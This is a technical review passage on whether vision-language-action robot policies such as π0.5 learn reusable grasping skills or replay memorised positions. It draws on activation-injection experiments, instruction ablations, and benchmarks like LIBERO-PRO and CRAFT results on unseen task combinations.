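A skill is reusable, so a policy that can grasp a cup should still grasp it when the cup is moved or the preceding step changes. Researchers can test this by watching the robot, without identifying any feature in its activations. They have to change the layout, because a robot that follows a stored path to fixed coordinates looks just as competent on the training layout.

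### Three policies that agree on the training layout

Suppose that in every demonstration the cup was 30 cm to the right of the hand and a can was 60 cm to the right. One policy finds the cup in the image and reaches for it. A second has learned that "cup" means whatever is near the 30 cm mark, and uses the camera only to line up its fingers. A third moves 30 cm to the right and closes its fingers without looking. All three reproduce the demonstrated commands, so they have the same training loss. They differ when the objects move:

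| New layout | Finds the cup | Relies on the usual place | Replays the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at 35 cm, can at 60 cm | takes the cup | takes the cup | misses |
| Can at 30 cm, cup at 60 cm | takes the cup | takes the can | takes the can |
| Can at 35 cm, cup at 60 cm | takes the cup | takes the can | misses |

The second policy has a working grasp but chooses its target by the wrong rule.

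The LIBERO demonstrations do little to rule out the second and third policies. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that the target occupies one of only two positions across the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, so a policy can learn to treat an object's name as a position. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, showed this with four VLAs. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre of the scene and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner. The policies still succeeded in 86% to 99% of trials, although the real cream cheese and soup were elsewhere. When Li moved the targets, the hand still went to the old location and picked up whatever was there, and all four policies scored zero.

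Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested π0.5 with all three kinds of change in the table. The policy followed a target shifted by 10 cm. When they swapped two objects, it often went for the one now in the target's usual place. In nine trials that combined a swap with a shift, it tracked the wrong object to its new position every time. The second policy behaves this way, and Chen and colleagues conclude that π0.5 was neither replaying fixed coordinates nor ignoring the camera.

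### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues come closer to the third description. They argue that VLAs contain "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning paths tied to positions in the workspace. Their main experiment with π0.5 has four steps:

1. Run task A successfully and record the residual stream at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, for all 50 actions in each chunk.
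2. Start task B, with its own scene and instruction.
3. At every step, overwrite those two layers with the recording from the same step of task A.
4. Compare the resulting action with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

*Δ* = cos(action, A's action) − cos(action, B's action)

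If the two similarities are 0.55 and 0.15, *Δ* is 0.40 and the robot is moving more like task A. The override rate is the share of cases in which *Δ* exceeds 0.05, leaving out near-ties between −0.05 and 0.05. Grant and colleagues also report rates that include the near-ties:

| Policy | Override rate | With near-ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
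| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The injection stopped every policy from doing task B, but only π0.5's movements resembled those of task A by every count. For X-VLA and GR00T, the rates with near-ties compare the hand's velocity instead of the commanded action. With commanded actions, X-VLA's rate is even lower, at 39.5%. GR00T's drop comes mainly from the change of measure, since only 5.6% of its comparisons were near-ties. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the vision-language backbone. The intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA, where it replaced only what part of each layer adds to the residual stream and let the rest of task B's activations through.

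As a control, Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same magnitude into π0.5. The robot failed at task B in all 50 episodes, but its actions were no closer to task A's than to task B's. The recorded activations therefore do more than disturb the policy.

The order of the recorded steps matters less than the word "program" suggests. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the steps, the override rate fell only from 100% to 87%. The override rate evidently reflects the general direction of movement as well as the sequence. Grant and colleagues also compared the shape of the whole path, and by that measure 87% of injected rollouts were closer to task A.

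A repeat of the experiment on a UR10e, a physical robot arm, used a π0.5 policy trained on seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, injecting activations from block stacking made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials. Injecting activations from the toy task during the block-stacking instruction made the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy and failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never performed the task it wasn't instructed to do, and with random directions injected, it did so in one of 48 trials.

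Grant and colleagues then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 cm before injecting. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its fingers without grasping the object. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

### Why some replay was inevitable

Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, which are numbered from 0. After they are overwritten for every action in the chunk, almost nothing remains that could adjust the movement to the scene, so injecting the activations is close to replaying the old motor commands.

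An additional test by Grant and colleagues confirms this. π0.5 starts each chunk from random noise and adds a series of predicted changes. Overwriting the last layers fixes those changes, so the result is

action = A's action + (new noise − A's noise)

The policy reproduced task A's action exactly when given the same noise as in task A. Fresh noise produced errors two to four times as large as the action itself. The simulated trials, unlike the physical ones, did not reuse the original noise, which helps explain why their actions resembled task A's without matching them.

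A policy with a perfectly general grasp would give the same result. Suppose its early layers locate the cup 30 cm to the right and pass "move 30 cm right" to its last layers. If someone records the last layers' activations and replays them after the cup has moved, the hand will still move 30 cm right. The random-direction control doesn't rule out this possibility, because random activations contain no recorded movement to replay.

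When Grant and colleagues gave the same policy task A's instruction without injecting activations, it did go to the displaced object. They acknowledge that the fixed coordinates therefore come from the injected activations. The 50 trials show that the last layers hold a movement computed for one layout rather than a general command such as "grasp the block". The trials don't show whether the earlier layers computed that movement from the image or from memory.

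A more informative experiment would inject activations into an early layer of the expert while later layers still had access to information about the current scene. If the hand then went to the object's new position, the injected activations would specify a skill or a target, and the later layers would compute the movement. Grant and colleagues used earlier layers in OpenVLA-OFT, but a single network there processes images, instruction and actions, so overwriting its activations can also replace information about the scene.

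The override rate was 100% whether Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168 episodes or 1,693. We would expect this if the rate mostly depends on how close the injection is to the output.

### Where the policy selects its goal

Grant and colleagues tested an earlier stage, the vision-language backbone. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, which reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal from 139 to 12 of 150 episodes. They then added one vector at layer 2 of the backbone, calculated from the difference between activations with the true instruction and with the filler. With this vector, the policy succeeded in 113 episodes, compared with 6 for a random vector of the same length and 2 for a vector for another task.

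Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. A small edit to the backbone can therefore select the task in most of these policies, while the rest of the network computes the movement from live images. But the vectors came from rollouts in the same scene, so the experiment doesn't show that the edits would still work if the objects moved. The edits also supplied a goal where there was none, which may be easier than overriding a competing instruction.

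Chen and colleagues replaced everything that π0.5's action expert reads from the backbone. They took the replacement from the first moment of another task whose target was also present in the scene. The hand ended nearer to that other target in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the controls. The robot never completed the other task. The replacement also froze the policy's view of the scene, so the robot could not correct its movement.

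A cleaner version of the experiment kept the image and replaced only the effect of the instruction for a single decision. The change in the action had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the demonstrated movement for the substituted task, compared with 0.18 for other tasks. These experiments support the view that the backbone selects the task and the expert produces the movement. The backbone could be selecting an object, a usual place or a whole familiar task.

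### When the instruction makes little difference

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave VLAs nonsense such as "xxx" instead of the instruction to pick up the salad dressing. The robot made nearly the same movement as before. It also reached for the dressing's usual location after they removed the bottle.

How much an empty instruction matters depends on whether the scene gives the task away, as it often does in LIBERO-Object but not in LIBERO-Goal, with its single shared scene. Grant and colleagues measured success with the correct instruction and with none:

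| Policy | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Grant and colleagues concluded from an earlier, smaller version of their study that policies do as well without an instruction as with one. In the larger experiments, they found that this holds only for some policies and tasks.

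A policy can need an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Changing the object's name had no detectable effect on where the hand finished. Yet a linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues studied how π0.5 responds when a change to the scene or the instruction calls for a different action. In 69% of 381 rollouts, the policy followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes another demonstrated one. In 27% it followed the new requirement at least approximately, and in 4% its movement became incoherent. On LIBERO-Goal, a new instruction often triggered a familiar task other than the one requested. The policy was clearly responding to the words, but it used them to select among demonstrated tasks.

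A single score for a whole rollout can also hide the point at which an input matters. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) removed language, camera images or joint readings from OpenVLA-OFT's input during one phase of a task at a time. The most important input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. An instruction might therefore matter when the robot chooses a destination but not when it closes its fingers.

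### Blending two learned tasks

If a policy has separate skills, researchers should be able to join the first half of one task to the second half of another. Li did this with π0, a predecessor of π0.5. For each task, Li ran the policy on 20 demonstrations and averaged each layer's activations at the instruction's tokens. The result, which Li calls a text latent, contains enough information to identify the task. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 16% of LIBERO-Goal trials, and adding the task's text latent raised this to 82%.

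To join two tasks with text latents *T*₁ and *T*₂, Li changes the activations *h* at step *i* as follows:

*h* ← *h* + [(1 − *α*)*T*₁ + *αT*₂] − [(1 − *α*)*T*₂ + *αT*₁],  where *α* = *i*/*λ*

The number *λ* sets how many steps the change from one task to the other takes. The added terms simplify to (1 − 2*α*)(*T*₁ − *T*₂). With *λ* = 60, the edit pushes fully towards task 1 at the start, half as strongly at step 15 and not at all at step 30. It then pushes towards task 2, reaching full strength at step 60.

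For example, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on the cabinet, but not to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li built 20 new tasks of this kind. π0 succeeded in 9% of trials unmodified and 83% with blending. Three other VLAs, without blending, scored between 1% and 21%.

Li concludes that π0 has separate skills that can be combined, but doesn't combine them by itself. The second half of that conclusion is supported by a simpler method, which gives π0 the first task's instruction and switches to the second task's halfway through. This achieved 69% without editing any activations, so most of the improvement can come from someone else deciding what π0 should do and when. In the terms of option theory, Li supplied the policy over options, and a timer replaced the termination condition. Li had to shorten *λ* to 14 for a task in which the bottle was already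 near the bowl. Kobayashi and colleagues' small models likewise followed new sequences of subgoals when a controller supplied the order.

The pieces that π0 recombined also seem tied to places. In one test, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had been and moved the bottle to another reachable spot. Given the text latent and instruction for moving the wine bottle, π0 picked up the orange juice. It succeeded in 85% of trials across four such tasks. The policy could combine movements to different places in a new order, but it wasn't locating the object named in the instruction.

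### Current scores on moved objects

LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark based on these observations, changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. When Zhou and colleagues introduced it, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on all four task sets with changed positions, and π0.5 scored at most 38%, although all three exceeded 90% on the original tasks.

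Newer policies do better but still lose much of their success. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) and *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) each present a new policy. Chen and colleagues retrained π0.5 on extra demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. The table gives averages over the four task sets, rounded to whole percentages:

| Policy | Positions swapped | Task changed | Reported in |
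|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | *Video Prediction Policy 2* |
| π0.5 | 27% | 26% | Chen and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1% | 20% | Chen and colleagues |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 18% | 21% | *HABILIS Brain 0* |
| π0.5, retrained on extra scenes | 59% | 28% | Chen and colleagues |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42% | 48% | *Video Prediction Policy 2* |

The two rows for the standard π0.5 show very different scores on changed tasks. Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions to the policy, which may explain much of the gap. Some near-zero scores in the literature may therefore be due to a fault in the benchmark.

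Scores on LIBERO-Plus are much higher. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its policy and 85.7% for π0.5. The benchmark varies the camera, the robot's starting position, lighting, background, image noise, wording and object layout. Many of these changes leave the demonstrated movement correct, so a policy that has memorised the movement can still succeed. HABILIS Brain 0 likewise scored 93% on LIBERO-PRO with reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* acknowledges that its method doesn't solve large rearrangements of the scene.

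Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily help a policy handle moved objects. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy scored zero on all five tasks with swapped objects, before and after reinforcement learning. *RageVLA* (2026) did better by varying the layouts in training and giving the policy the objects' positions as a separate input. It kept most of its success when targets were moved by up to 28 cm along one axis, while π0.5 lost nearly all of its success. It also had the best LIBERO-PRO result among VLAs, with only 0.21 billion parameters.

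Chen and colleagues used a physical arm to test how training data affects a policy. They trained one policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 spread over four layouts. With objects in new positions, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training on matched pairs of scenes in the same update raised the 30 to 35. The reliance of VLAs on objects being in their usual place therefore comes at least partly from the demonstrations.

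### Unseen combinations of skills

Changing the step that comes before a skill tests whether the skill can be recombined with others. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove as separate tasks, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test with four coloured cubes and four coloured plates. In the demonstrations, each cube always went on the plate of the same colour, so they included every cube and every plate but only 4 of the 16 combinations. After standard fine-tuning, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in at least 98.8% of trials on the demonstrated combinations and in 1.1% to 8.4% on the other 12.

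On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with demonstrated combinations and 9 of 60 with new ones. In one failure, the robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate. It picked up the right cube but put it on the blue plate, following the demonstrated pairing.

Yang and colleagues reduced this problem with a training method called CRAFT. It gives the action expert two inputs from the backbone, a skill vector based on the images and instruction and a state vector based on the images alone. Training then works in two ways:

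- It swaps skill vectors between demonstrations, so that the vector for "pick the blue cube" from one recording also has to produce the right movement in another.
- It keeps an image but changes the instruction to a new combination. Nobody has demonstrated the correct movement for that pair, so the method tests the resulting skill vector on a recording that does contain the required skill.

CRAFT raised success on new combinations to between 64.3% and 84.2% in simulation, and to 43 of 60 trials on the physical robot. With a third step, pressing a coloured button, success in simulation ranged from 31.9% to 62.6%. Every task used the same order of operations, so these results don't show that a policy can perform its skills in a new order.

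When π0.5 was trained only to make its skill vectors interchangeable between recordings, it succeeded in 0.3% of trials on new combinations. It also needed to learn to produce the right vector for an unfamiliar instruction.
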